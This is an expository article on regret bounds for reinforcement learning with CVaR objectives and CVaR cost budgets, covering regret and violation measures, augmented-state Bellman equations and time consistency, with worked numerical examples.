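# Regret bounds for reinforcement learning under a CVaR limit

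## What does it mean to put a budget on tail risk?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. In the standard version, the agent tries to maximize its average reward. Rare and very bad outcomes can occur even when the average is good, and in some uses they are the main worry. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) summarizes these outcomes as the average of a chosen share of the worst results, such as the worst 5% or 1%. An agent can try to make this tail average as good as possible, or it can pursue ordinary reward while keeping the tail average of some cost, such as damage or financial loss, within a budget. In both cases, the agent usually starts without knowing how its environment behaves and makes mistakes while it learns. A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much those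 mistakes can add up to.

### The decision process

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines the finite-horizon version, which has S states, A actions and H steps. One run through the H steps is an episode. At step h the agent observes the state s_h, picks an action a_h and receives a reward r_h. The environment then draws the next state at random from a distribution P_h(· | s_h, a_h). These distributions, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the total reward of an episode, and the value of a policy is its expected return.

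For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the state is its position, an action is a direction of travel, and the robot earns a reward when it drops off a parcel. Avoiding collisions is separate from performing the task, so Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the agent both a reward that measures task performance and a cost that measures safety. The total cost C of an episode is the sum of the costs at its steps.

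If the agent knew the transition probabilities, it could compute the policy with the highest expected return by finding the best action for each state at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the start. That policy depends only on the current state and the step number, but under a tail criterion the agent may also have to remember its return so far. In the learning problem the transition probabilities are unknown, though theorists often assume that the agent knows the rewards. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) makes this assumption and remarks that learning the rewards is not a main obstacle. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) makes the same assumption for CVaR, where it is somewhat stronger because the agent must know the whole distribution of a random reward and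 not just its mean.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Suppose that under some policy the robot's total damage in an episode is 0 with probability 0.90, 50 with probability 0.08 and 200 with probability 0.02. The mean damage is 0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 200 = 8.

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. For the robot, it is 50 at α = 0.05 and 0 at α = 0.10, because damage occurs in exactly 10% of episodes. If the worst collision cost 2,000 instead of 200, VaR at both levels would stay the same. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, regard this insensitivity as good or bad depending on the purpose. Where data on extreme losses are poor, a measure that leaves them out is statistically more stable. But it also lets a decision-maker take on a small chance of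 an enormous loss without changing the measured risk.

VaR can also penalise diversification. For example, if two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.04, each has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.05. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. This never happens with CVaR because it is a "coherent" risk measure, and one of the axioms of coherence is that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks.

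CVaR at level α is the average of the worst α share of outcomes. At α = 0.10 the robot's tail contains every episode with damage, and the average is (0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 200) / 0.10 = 80. At α = 0.05 the tail takes in the 2% of episodes that cost 200, and needs another 3% to be complete. Those come out of the 8% that cost 50:

(0.02 × 200 + 0.03 × 50) / 0.05 = 110.

With a worst collision of 2,000 the figure would be 830.

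The second calculation splits a block of identical outcomes, which is easy to get wrong. Episodes that cost 50 or more average 80 and make up 10% of the total, while those that cost more than 50 average 200 and make up only 2%. Neither group is exactly the worst fraction α of episodes. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) splits the block to get that fraction, and shows that CVaR then varies continuously with α and is coherent, while the two cruder averages are not coherent in general. Small MDPs with a few possible costs produce such blocks. Finance writers usually quote the confidence level 1 − α, so their 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

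For returns, the bad outcomes are the low ones, so CVaR is the average of the lowest α share. A cautious agent therefore wants the CVaR of its return to be high and the CVaR of its cost to be low. The level α sets how cautious the agent is. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) note in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that α = 1 gives the ordinary mean, and that the CVaR approaches the worst possible return as α approaches 0.

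### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise directly. Which episodes belong to the worst 5% depends on the policy, so every change of policy moves the cutoff as well. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this for continuous distributions, and their 2002 paper extended it to all distributions with a finite mean:

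CVaR_α(C) = min over b of { b + E[(C − b)^+] / α }.

Here b is a threshold and (C − b)^+ is the excess, the amount by which the cost C exceeds b, or zero if it does not. The table shows the formula worked out for the robot.

| Threshold b | Expected excess | Formula at α = 0.10 | Formula at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 80 | 160 |
| 20 | 6 | 80 | 140 |
| 50 | 3 | 80 | 110 |
| 100 | 2 | 120 | 140 |
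| 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

At α = 0.05 and b = 50, only the worst collisions exceed the threshold, each by 150. The expected excess is 0.02 × 150 = 3, and 50 + 3 / 0.05 = 110, which matches the direct calculation. No other threshold gives a lower value.

Raising b by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and shrinks the second by that amount times P(C > b) / α, since only costs above b have their excess reduced. The total therefore falls while P(C > b) is greater than α and rises once it is below α. The minimum is at the VaR, so minimizing over b also gives the VaR.

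Sometimes more than one threshold is optimal. At α = 0.10, every threshold from 0 to 50 gives the optimal value of 80. Chen gives a simpler example, a return that is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, for which every threshold between 0 and 1 is optimal. Any proof that relies on finding a unique optimal threshold fails in such cases.

For returns the formula is the mirror image, with the shortfall (b − X)^+ in place of the excess:

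CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)^+] / α }.

Once b is fixed, only an expectation remains, which an agent can estimate by averaging over the episodes it has seen. Computing the tail average therefore takes an expectation and a search over one number. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising CVaR over decisions gives the same answer as minimising the bracketed expression over decisions and thresholds together. In 2002 they also showed that the CVaR of the cost is at most d exactly when some threshold b brings the bracketed expression down to d or less. If the robot's limit at α = 0.05 were 120, the single threshold b = 50 would be enough to show that the policy meets it. A badly chosen threshold such as b = 20, which gives 140, would not show whether the policy meets the limit.

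In sequential decisions, the excess depends on the total cost of the episode and does not split into a separate term for each step. The backward computation described above therefore needs an extra variable that tracks the running total.

### Two problems

Researchers have put tail risk into reinforcement learning in two main ways:

(1) maximise CVaR_α(return) over all policies;

(2) maximise the expected total reward over all policies whose total cost satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.

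Wang and colleagues study problem (1), in which the same signal defines both the goal and the risk. In problem (2), d is the cost budget. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) formulated a CVaR-constrained problem of this type, along with a variant that limits the probability of a high cost. Problems (1) and (2) both apply CVaR once, to the episode's total. Applying it at every step gives a different criterion, iterated CVaR.

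The budget also limits how often high costs occur. CVaR is never smaller than VaR, so if a policy has CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, its cost exceeds d with probability at most α. The converse is false. The robot's cost exceeds 50 in only 2% of episodes, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 110. Tangri and Calliess want to limit the probability itself, and describe CVaR as a tractable and conservative substitute. They object, however, that a CVaR estimate uses only the worst fraction α of episodes and becomes unstable when α is small. At α = 0.01, only ten of a thousand episodes belong to the tail. They instead propose a bound based on the mean and variance of the cost, which uses every episode but rules out some policies that the CVaR limit would allow.

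Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, argue for limiting the cost's CVaR rather than subtracting a multiple of it from the reward and maximising the result. Subtraction, they argue, presupposes a common scale, and there may be no sensible rate at which to trade a little more risk for a little more average return. They study problem (2) reduced to a single repeated decision, in which the agent picks one of several options with unknown cost distributions and wants the lowest mean cost among those whose CVaR is within the limit.

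In problem (1), every policy is allowed, though some are worse than others. The formula also suits this problem because the agent maximises over the policy and b together. In problem (2), only policies that meet the budget are allowed, and there may be none. If every route through the warehouse carries some risk of damage, no policy meets a budget of zero. Kagrecha and colleagues call an option a "deceiver" if it breaks the limit but has a mean cost no higher than that of the best permitted option. An agent that kept choosing deceivers would seem to do very well if judged by the mean alone. Problem (2) therefore needs two measures of performance, one for the reward the agent gives up and one for its breaches of the budget.

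### Learning, regret and optimism

The agent plays K episodes and chooses a policy before each one, using what it saw in the earlier episodes. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treat the tension between exploration (acting to gain information about the environment) and exploitation (acting on the information the agent already has) as central to this setting. A delivery robot that always takes the corridor it knows will never discover a shorter one, but if it keeps trying new corridors, it will deliver few parcels.

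Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent played. If an agent keeps playing a policy that falls short by 0.1, its regret is 1,000 after 10,000 episodes and grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than K, so the average gap per episode approaches zero. For example, if regret equals √K, it is 10 after 100 episodes, an average of 0.1 per episode, and 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01.

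Theorists usually state such results in Õ notation. A regret of Õ(√(SAK)) is at most √(SAK) times a fixed constant and some logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly. Ignoring those logarithms, quadrupling the number of episodes or states doubles the bound. The notation omits the constant, which can be large. Chen gives a constant of 25 for the leading term, √(SAK/α), of a CVaR bound for returns between 0 and 1. With 10 states, 4 actions and α = 0.05, that term drops below K, the largest possible regret, only after 500,000 episodes, even with the logarithmic factor set to 1.

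Many algorithms with sublinear regret rely on optimism. Before each episode, the agent calculates the highest value each policy could have given the data so far, and plays the policy with the highest result. If the policy is as good as that estimate, the agent loses nothing. If it is worse, the agent has gathered data where it knew too little, and these data correct the estimate. The loss in an episode is therefore at most the remaining uncertainty about the policy played. Uncertainty about something the agent has tried n times typically shrinks like 1/√n, and the sum of 1/√n for n from 1 to K is less than 2√K, which is the source of most of the √K rates in this field.

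For problem (1), *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) shifts probability from the lower to the upper tail of the estimated return distribution, while the agent still looks for the policy with the best CVaR. This optimism is compatible with caution because the agent is optimistic about what it does not yet know about the environment, but cautious about the bad luck that would remain even if it knew the environment perfectly.

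Optimism can lead an agent to exceed its cost budget while it is learning. The algorithm of Kagrecha and colleagues keeps an option available as long as its estimated CVaR exceeds the limit by no more than the margin of error. Some of those options are too risky, and the agent keeps trying them until it has enough data to rule them out.

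## How is regret measured under a tail limit?

When the goal is the best possible CVaR of the return, regret keeps its usual form, with CVaR in place of the mean. Let X(π) be the return of an episode under policy π, let π_k be the policy the agent plays in episode k, and let π* be the best policy. Wang and colleagues then define

CVaR regret(K) = Σ_k [ CVaR_α(X(π*)) − CVaR_α(X(π_k)) ],

where the sum runs over the K episodes. No term can be negative, because no policy has a higher CVaR than π*. The agent chooses each π_k from random data, so the sum is itself random. Wang and colleagues prove upper bounds that hold with probability at least 1 − δ for a small δ fixed in advance, whereas Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the expected value of the sum.

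### Regret and violation

A cost budget calls for two sums. Let V(π) be the expected return of a policy and C(π) the total cost of an episode. The benchmark π* is now the policy with the highest V(π) among those with CVaR_α(C(π)) ≤ d, and

regret(K) = Σ_k [ V(π*) − V(π_k) ],

signed violation(K) = Σ_k [ CVaR_α(C(π_k)) − d ].

*Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP* (Ghosh and Moharrami, 2025) uses the same pair, but with entropic risk, which weights bad outcomes exponentially, in place of CVaR.

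If only regret is measured, an agent can score better by breaking the budget, as with the "deceivers" of Kagrecha and colleagues. Suppose the delivery robot's best route within the budget delivers 10 parcels per episode on average, while a reckless route delivers 12 and breaks the budget. An agent that always takes the reckless route has a regret of −2 per episode, or −2,000 after 1,000 episodes. Measuring only violation is also inadequate, because a robot that never leaves its dock may cause no damage but delivers nothing. A useful guarantee therefore needs both cumulative regret and cumulative violation to grow more slowly than K.

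Negative terms can also cancel the regret from poor episodes. If the agent alternates between the reckless route and a route that delivers 8 parcels, its regret is zero, although it never plays a policy that is both permitted and good. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) therefore also studies positive regret, which counts every negative term as zero. An upper bound on positive regret is also an upper bound on ordinary regret, but the converse is false.

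### Signed and positive violation

The same correction applies to the costs:

positive violation(K) = Σ_k [ CVaR_α(C(π_k)) − d ]^+.

If the limit is d = 10, an agent that alternates between a policy with CVaR 12 and one with CVaR 8 exceeds it in every other episode. Over an even number of episodes K, the excesses of +2 and −2 cancel, so the signed violation is zero. The positive violation counts only the +2 excesses, which add up to K.

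Papers use different names for these sums. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, call the signed sum, which they cut off at zero, "soft" and the positive sum "hard". *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses "strong" for the positive versions of both regret and violation. The choice of sum affects what theorists can prove. Efroni and colleagues bounded the positive sums for their algorithms based on linear programming, but only the signed sums for their algorithms that need less computation.

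Zhou and colleagues regard the signed sum as the standard measure for budgets on a long-run average. When the cost is electricity, a frugal week can make up for a wasteful one, but a careful episode does not repair collision damage from an earlier one. A tail limit weakens the case for the signed sum further, because a mix of policies can have a higher CVaR than the average of their CVaRs. In the example, the two policies' CVaRs average 10, but the worst α share of their pooled episodes can average more than 10.

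### No violation in any episode

Sublinear positive violation still permits breaches while the agent learns. The strictest standard requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies meet the budget. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) formulated this standard for limits on expected cost, and the other results in this subsection also concern expected cost.

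An agent with no prior knowledge cannot guarantee that it will stay within the limit, since any policy it tries in the first episode might break it. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget by a positive margin, and that it knows this cost. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, make a similar assumption and remark that the agent could estimate an unknown margin by playing the safe policy for a while. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, need the agent to know only an upper bound on the safe policy's cost, as long as that bound is also below the budget.

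The margin gives the agent room to try policies it is unsure about, so a small margin slows learning. Let m be the known margin of the starting policy and M the largest margin of any policy. Zuo and Stradi prove a regret of Õ(√K/M + 1/(mM)), leaving out the numbers of states, actions and steps, and show that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. With m = 0.01, M = 0.5, K = 10,000 and all constants equal to 1, each term is 200, for a total of 400. The total would be 10,000 for an algorithm whose regret grows like √K/m.

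Liu and colleagues can keep the violation below a constant that does not grow with K even if the agent has no safe policy to start from, but they measure violation as the signed sum, set to zero if negative. For a CVaR budget, starting with a safe policy would mean knowing a policy and an upper bound, below d, on the CVaR of its cost.

### The choice of benchmark

The meaning of a regret bound depends on the set of policies from which π* is chosen. Wang et al. and Bastani et al. allow all history-dependent policies, which may use everything that has happened so far in the episode. Wang, Liang et al. (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, also seek the best history-dependent policy, for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

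A smaller policy class makes the benchmark easier to match. Suppose the best history-dependent policy has a CVaR of 0.6, while the best policy that looks only at the current state and step has 0.5. An agent that settles on the second policy has no further regret against the smaller class, but its regret against the larger class grows by 0.1 per episode, or 1,000 over 10,000 episodes. Its regret against the smaller class is therefore sublinear, even though its CVaR stays 0.1 below the optimum.

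When CVaR is the objective, Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy using only the step, the current state and the return so far can do as well as any history-dependent policy. The problem is harder when CVaR is a constraint. Ghosh and Moharrami define regret against the best history-dependent policy that satisfies the constraint, and give an example in which no policy based on the state and step alone is optimal. They then assume that some policy based on the state and a tracking variable is optimal. If that assumption fails in a given problem, their theorem does not bound regret against the best history-dependent policy.

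If a risky route has an expected cost of 20, a safe one has a cost of 0 and the limit on expected cost is 10, the best policy may be to choose between them by tossing a coin. Efroni and colleagues therefore let the benchmark choose its actions at random. They also assume that at least one policy meets the constraints, because otherwise there would be no benchmark.

### Returns up to 1 or up to H

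Published rates often differ by powers of H, partly because papers scale rewards differently. Some scale them so that the return of an episode lies between 0 and 1, while others allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so the return can reach H. Dividing all returns by H divides both their CVaR and the regret by H. The bound of Bastani and colleagues, with returns up to H, is of order H^(3/2) √(S³AK) / α. Dividing it by H gives √(S³AHK) / α, the form in which Wang and colleagues compare it with their own √(SAK) / α. When costs are rescaled, the budget d and any safety margin must be rescaled by the same factor.

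Dividing by H is safe only if no single step's reward exceeds 1/H of the largest possible return. A robot that receives its whole reward on delivery violates this condition. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes a limit on the reward at each step from the weaker requirement that the total be at most 1, and notes that bounds proved under the first gain extra powers of H under the second. This distinction raises the question of whether long episodes are harder to learn from. For expected return, *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) found that the main term of the regret need not grow with H once the total is at most 1. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) then showed that the data needed to find a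 good policy grow only logarithmically with H.

Another power of H appears when the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, because the agent then has to learn SAH distributions instead of SA. Chen and colleagues point out that two published bounds for UCB-VI, a standard optimistic algorithm for expected return, differ in H for this reason. The table gives UCB-VI's leading rates, without logarithmic factors.

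| Transition probabilities | Return up to H | Return up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | H√(SAK) | √(SAK) |
| May differ at each step | √(SAH³K) | √(SAHK) |

Wang and colleagues assume that transition probabilities are the same at every step and that returns are at most 1, so their rate contains no H. Rates can also be confusing to compare because some papers count steps, T = KH, rather than episodes, which turns H√(SAK) into √(HSAT).

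### What low regret guarantees

CVaR regret compares policies rather than realized outcomes. The agent plays π_k once and sees one return, but the regret term for episode k is the gap in CVaR, computed over all the returns that π_k could have produced. Exploring with a careless policy therefore adds that policy's full gap to the regret, even if the robot gets through the episode undamaged.

Low regret does not rule out severe damage in a single episode, however. In the earlier example, the robot's damage had a CVaR of 110 at α = 0.05. If no policy could do better, an agent that followed the robot's policy from the start would have zero regret, yet it would still have a collision with damage of 200 in about one episode out of fifty. A CVaR budget of d likewise allows single episodes whose cost exceeds d.

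Wang and colleagues write that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration", unlike methods that only look for a good policy by the end of training. At most, low regret limits the total shortfall across episodes. With returns between 0 and 1, a regret of 100 after 10,000 episodes could come from a gap of 0.01 in every episode, or from 100 episodes under the worst possible policy and 9,900 under the best one.

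### From low regret to a near-optimal policy

Users often want one good policy at the end of training. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual criterion, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which requires the algorithm to output, after a limited number of episodes, a policy whose value is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy from the last episode may not qualify, because the agent may have been exploring then.

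A simple way to choose a single policy is to draw one of the K played policies uniformly at random. Its expected gap to the best policy is the regret divided by K. Since no gap is negative, Markov's inequality implies that the drawn policy's gap exceeds three times this mean with probability at most 1/3. If the regret is 100 after 10,000 episodes, the average gap is 0.01, and the drawn policy is within 0.03 of the best with probability at least 2/3. For a regret of order √(SAK/α), the average gap is of order √(SA/(αK)), so it falls to ε after about SA/(αε²) episodes.

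With a single draw, high confidence requires many episodes. At 99% confidence, Markov's inequality only bounds the gap by 100 times its mean. In this example that bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the usual claims for this conversion potentially misleading, since the number of episodes it needs grows like 1/δ². The conversion also requires a regret bound that the agent can compute in advance, because otherwise the agent cannot tell when to stop. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) reduces the number of episodes needed for high confidence by repeating the procedure about 3 log(1/δ) times (14 times for δ = 0.01), estimating the value of each resulting policy and keeping the best.

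Under CVaR, the agent must draw a policy once and keep it. If it drew again before every episode, it would be playing a mixture, whose CVaR can be worse than the average CVaR of its parts. Under a cost budget, the argument also requires positive regret and positive violation, because signed violations can cancel. If an agent alternates between policies with CVaRs of 12 and 8 under a budget of d = 10, its signed violation is zero, but half of all draws give a policy that exceeds the budget.

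### The CVaR of the total regret

Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) use a similar name for a different quantity. In *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, they apply CVaR to the learner's total regret. This total sums the ordinary gap in expected return over episodes, and the tail is the learning runs with the most regret. An agent can therefore do well by this measure and still settle on a policy with terrible rare outcomes, if that policy's average return is high.

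Bongole and colleagues draw an MDP from a prior (a probability distribution over MDPs), and the algorithm then learns in it for K episodes, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. CVaR is taken over the randomness in both the draw and the learning. They ask how low the best algorithm can keep this CVaR under the least favourable prior. Their α is a confidence level, so α = 0.99 refers to the worst 1% of runs.

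Bongole and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H√(AK log(1/(1 − α))), for α above 3/4 and K large enough. The proof uses environments with three states in which only the first action matters. One of the A actions leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2. The good state then gives a reward of 1 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, and the bad state gives none. Under the prior, every action is equally likely to be the better one. A learner that chooses the better action at most half the time loses at least (H − 1)εK/2. Bongole and colleagues make ε as large as they can while runs with this loss still make up the worst 1 − α share.

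The upper bound uses a version of UCB-VI whose regret exceeds a known level B with probability at most δ, in every environment. Total regret never exceeds KH, so its CVaR is at most B + KHδ/(1 − α), and choosing δ = (1 − α)/(KH) reduces the second term to 1. The resulting rate is H√(SAK) log(1/(1 − α)), up to other logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of states, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ in their dependence on α by a factor of √(log(1/(1 − α))). Moving from the worst 1% of runs to the worst 0.1% raises the lower bound by about 31%. The same change in the tail of the return has a larger effect on Chen's CVaR regret bound, multiplying its leading term √(SAK/α), where α is the tail fraction, by about 3.2.

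## Why does the best policy depend on costs already paid?

An agent that minimises its expected total cost can choose the action with the lowest expected future cost, because past costs add the same amount to the total whichever action it takes. Under a CVaR limit, past costs affect which action is best because they determine how close the episode is to the tail of the cost distribution.

### A two-step example

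Suppose an episode has two steps. The first costs 0 or 8 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and leads to the same state either way. At the second, the agent chooses between a safe action, which costs 2, and a gamble, which costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The goal is to minimize mean cost among policies whose CVaR at α = 0.10 is at most 10.

| Choice at the second step | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.10 |
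|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 6 | 10 |
| Always gamble | 5 | 14 |
| Gamble only after a cost of 8 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Gamble only after a cost of 0 | 5.5 | 10 |

The gamble costs 1 on average, half as much as the safe action. After a first cost of 0, losing the gamble brings the total to 10, which is no more than the total from taking the safe action after a first cost of 8. Losing the gamble after an 8 brings the total to 18. Gambling after an 8 with any positive probability pushes the CVaR above 10, so the best policy within the limit gambles only after a 0.

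A policy that sees only the current state and the step cannot make this distinction. Suppose it gambles with probability p. The total is then 18 with probability 0.05p, and the rest of the worst 10% of episodes cost 10, so

CVaR = [0.05p × 18 + (0.10 − 0.05p) × 10] / 0.10 = 10 + 4p.

A policy that ignores past costs must never gamble if it is to stay within the CVaR limit, so its mean cost is 6, compared with 5.5 for the best history-dependent policy.

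### The tracking variable

Letting the policy depend on the whole history would solve the problem in principle, but there are far too many histories. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about 10^16 sequences of states and actions. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that one extra number is enough when the aim is to optimise CVaR, which they call average value-at-risk. The agent starts the episode with a threshold b_1 and subtracts each reward, or each cost, as it arrives:

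b_{h+1} = b_h − r_h.

The pair (s_h, b_h) is the augmented state, and the decision process on these pairs is the augmented MDP. It is still Markov, because the next value of b depends only on its current value and the latest reward. The environment is the same as before, except that the agent now stores b and subtracts each reward from it. Chen points out that b can become negative.

Bäuerle and Ott keep this record by subtracting each cost from the threshold and, if later costs are discounted by a factor β per step, dividing the result by β. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost instead. For a fixed starting threshold, the two records contain the same information, but tracking the remaining threshold is better for computation because one set of equations covers every starting threshold.

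Sometimes the original state gives the agent enough information to act optimally. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) studies problems in which the agent only decides when to stop, and receives a payoff that depends on the state and time when it stops. No rewards accumulate before then, and an optimal rule needs only the current state and time.

### The Bellman equations

Once the starting threshold is fixed, the agent's task is to make the expected shortfall as small as possible. Let V_h(s, b) be the smallest expected final shortfall that it can achieve from state s at step h with tracking variable b. After the last step, b equals the starting threshold minus the return. If it is positive, the return fell short by exactly that amount, and if it is negative there is no shortfall. Wang and colleagues therefore write

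V_{H+1}(s, b) = b^+,

V_h(s, b) = min over a of E[ V_{h+1}(s′, b − r) ],

where the expectation is over the reward r and the next state s′ that follow action a. Equations of this type, which express the value at one step through the value at the next, are known as Bellman equations. Starting from the last step, the agent works backwards and records the best action for every pair (s, b). The shortfall no longer has to split into a separate term for each step, because the whole of it appears as a single charge at the end.

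It remains to choose the starting threshold:

best CVaR = max over b of { b − V_1(s_1, b) / α }.

The level α appears only in this outer search, so one backward computation is enough for every level of caution. Agents with different α follow the same table of actions but start from different thresholds.

For costs, the terminal cost is the excess over the threshold, so V_{H+1}(s, b) = (−b)^+, and the outer search minimises b + V_1(s_1, b)/α. Risk aversion affects the agent's choices only for intermediate values of b. Bäuerle and Ott show how the value function behaves at the two extremes. When b is negative, the total has already passed the threshold and each further unit of cost adds one unit of excess, so the agent minimises its expected remaining cost, as a risk-neutral agent would. When b is larger than any cost still to come, the excess is zero and every action is equally good.

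### Why one number is enough

The optimality theorem says that, for every starting threshold b,

V_1(s_1, b) = the smallest E_π[(b − X)^+] over all history-dependent policies π,

and that a policy which looks only at the step and the augmented state achieves this minimum without randomising. Bäuerle and Ott proved it for discounted costs, and Wang and colleagues give a direct proof for episodes of H steps.

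The proof uses backward induction to show that, from step h onwards, no policy can bring the expected shortfall below V_h(s, b), whatever history led to (s, b). After the last step, the claim holds because the shortfall is b^+ and no decisions remain. Now assume the claim holds for step h + 1, and consider any policy at step h, including one that uses the whole history or chooses its action a at random. The distribution of the reward r and the next state s′ depends only on s and a, and by assumption the expected shortfall from the next step on is at least V_{h+1}(s′, b − r). The expected shortfall after taking action a is therefore at least E[V_{h+1}(s′, b − r)], which is at least the minimum over actions, V_h(s, b). A policy that always takes the minimising action reaches this bound. Beyond s and b, the history doesn't matter because neither the probabilities nor the bound for the next step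 depend on it.

This solves the problem for a fixed threshold. The best CVaR is a maximum over both policies and thresholds, so the agent can find the best policy for each threshold and then pick the best threshold.

The theorem covers problems in which CVaR is the objective. When CVaR is a constraint, the agent must also account for the reward it gives up to reduce the excess.

### The example with a starting threshold of 10

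With b_1 = 10, a first cost of 0 leaves b at 10, and neither action can then produce an excess. A first cost of 8 leaves b at 2. The safe action then brings b to 0, with no excess, while the gamble brings it to −8 with probability 0.1, for an expected excess of 0.8, so the agent takes the safe action. The smallest expected excess is therefore 0, and the formula gives 10 + 0/0.10 = 10.

After a 0, both actions lead to the same CVaR, so either one satisfies the Bellman equations. Choosing the gamble for its lower mean cost gives the best policy in the first table. The next table shows the results for other starting thresholds.

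| Starting threshold b | After a cost of 0 | After a cost of 8 | Expected excess | b + excess / 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | gamble | 2 | 25 |
| 8 | safe | gamble | 0.5 | 13 |
| 9 | safe | gamble | 0.45 | 13.5 |
| 10 | either | safe | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | either | safe | 0 | 12 |

If the threshold b is 5, a cost of 8 has already taken the total past it. The agent then minimizes only its expected remaining cost, so it gambles when it should not. A policy can therefore be optimal for a badly chosen threshold and still be reckless.

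The last column falls to 13 at b = 8, rises, and then falls again to 10. A search that started at b = 5 and stopped when the value began to rise would choose b = 8 and a policy with a CVaR of 13. For any single policy, the expression is convex in b, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. But the outer search uses the best policy for each b, and the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex. Bäuerle and Ott warn of this and add that the value cannot change too abruptly. At level α, a small change in b changes the value by at most 1 + 1/α times as much. A fine enough search over the range of possible costs will therefore come as close to the minimum as desired.

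They also studied a game where a gambler starts with 5 units and bets on five rounds, each won with probability 0.8. At α = 0.877, the best policy bets everything each round and ends with either 160 units or nothing. At α = 0.025, it never bets. At α = 0.124, the best policy's worst 12.4% of outcomes averaged 5.70 units over 100,000 simulated games, compared with zero for the all-or-nothing policy. The gambler's capital already reflects past wins and losses, so in this game, once the starting threshold is fixed, the tracking variable gives no information beyond the capital and the round number.

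### Plans that look wrong later

A policy is time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given the history so far (Shapiro and Li, 2026, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*). A policy that is optimal for the CVaR of the total cost need not be time consistent.

In the two-step example, suppose the agent has paid 8 and now replans, applying the limit of 10 only to the cost still to come. The gamble's CVaR is 10, which is within the limit, and its mean is lower, so the agent gambles. It would also gamble after paying 0. An agent that replans this way therefore always gambles, and the CVaR of its total cost, measured from the start, is 14, which is above the limit.

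The problem remains even if the agent counts the 8 it has already paid. Suppose the limit is 14 instead. Always gambling meets this limit when measured from the start, and it has the lowest possible mean cost, 5. After paying 8, however, the agent faces a total of 8 or 18, and the CVaR of that total is 18. If it applied the limit then, it would switch to the safe action and raise its mean cost to 5.5. Always gambling meets the limit from the start because the tail also contains episodes that began with a cost of 0 and totalled only 10. An agent that considers only its present situation leaves these episodes out.

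A plan can also be optimal at the start and wasteful later. Bäuerle and Ott give an example with α = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.4. After the first step, the agent has a one-half chance of being in a bad state, where it must pay 1, or 0.4 after discounting. Otherwise it can choose to pay nothing or 0.5, which is 0.2 after discounting. Both options are below 0.4, so the worst half of outcomes costs 0.4 in either case. A plan that pays 0.5 for no benefit is therefore among the optimal plans that depend only on the current state and step.

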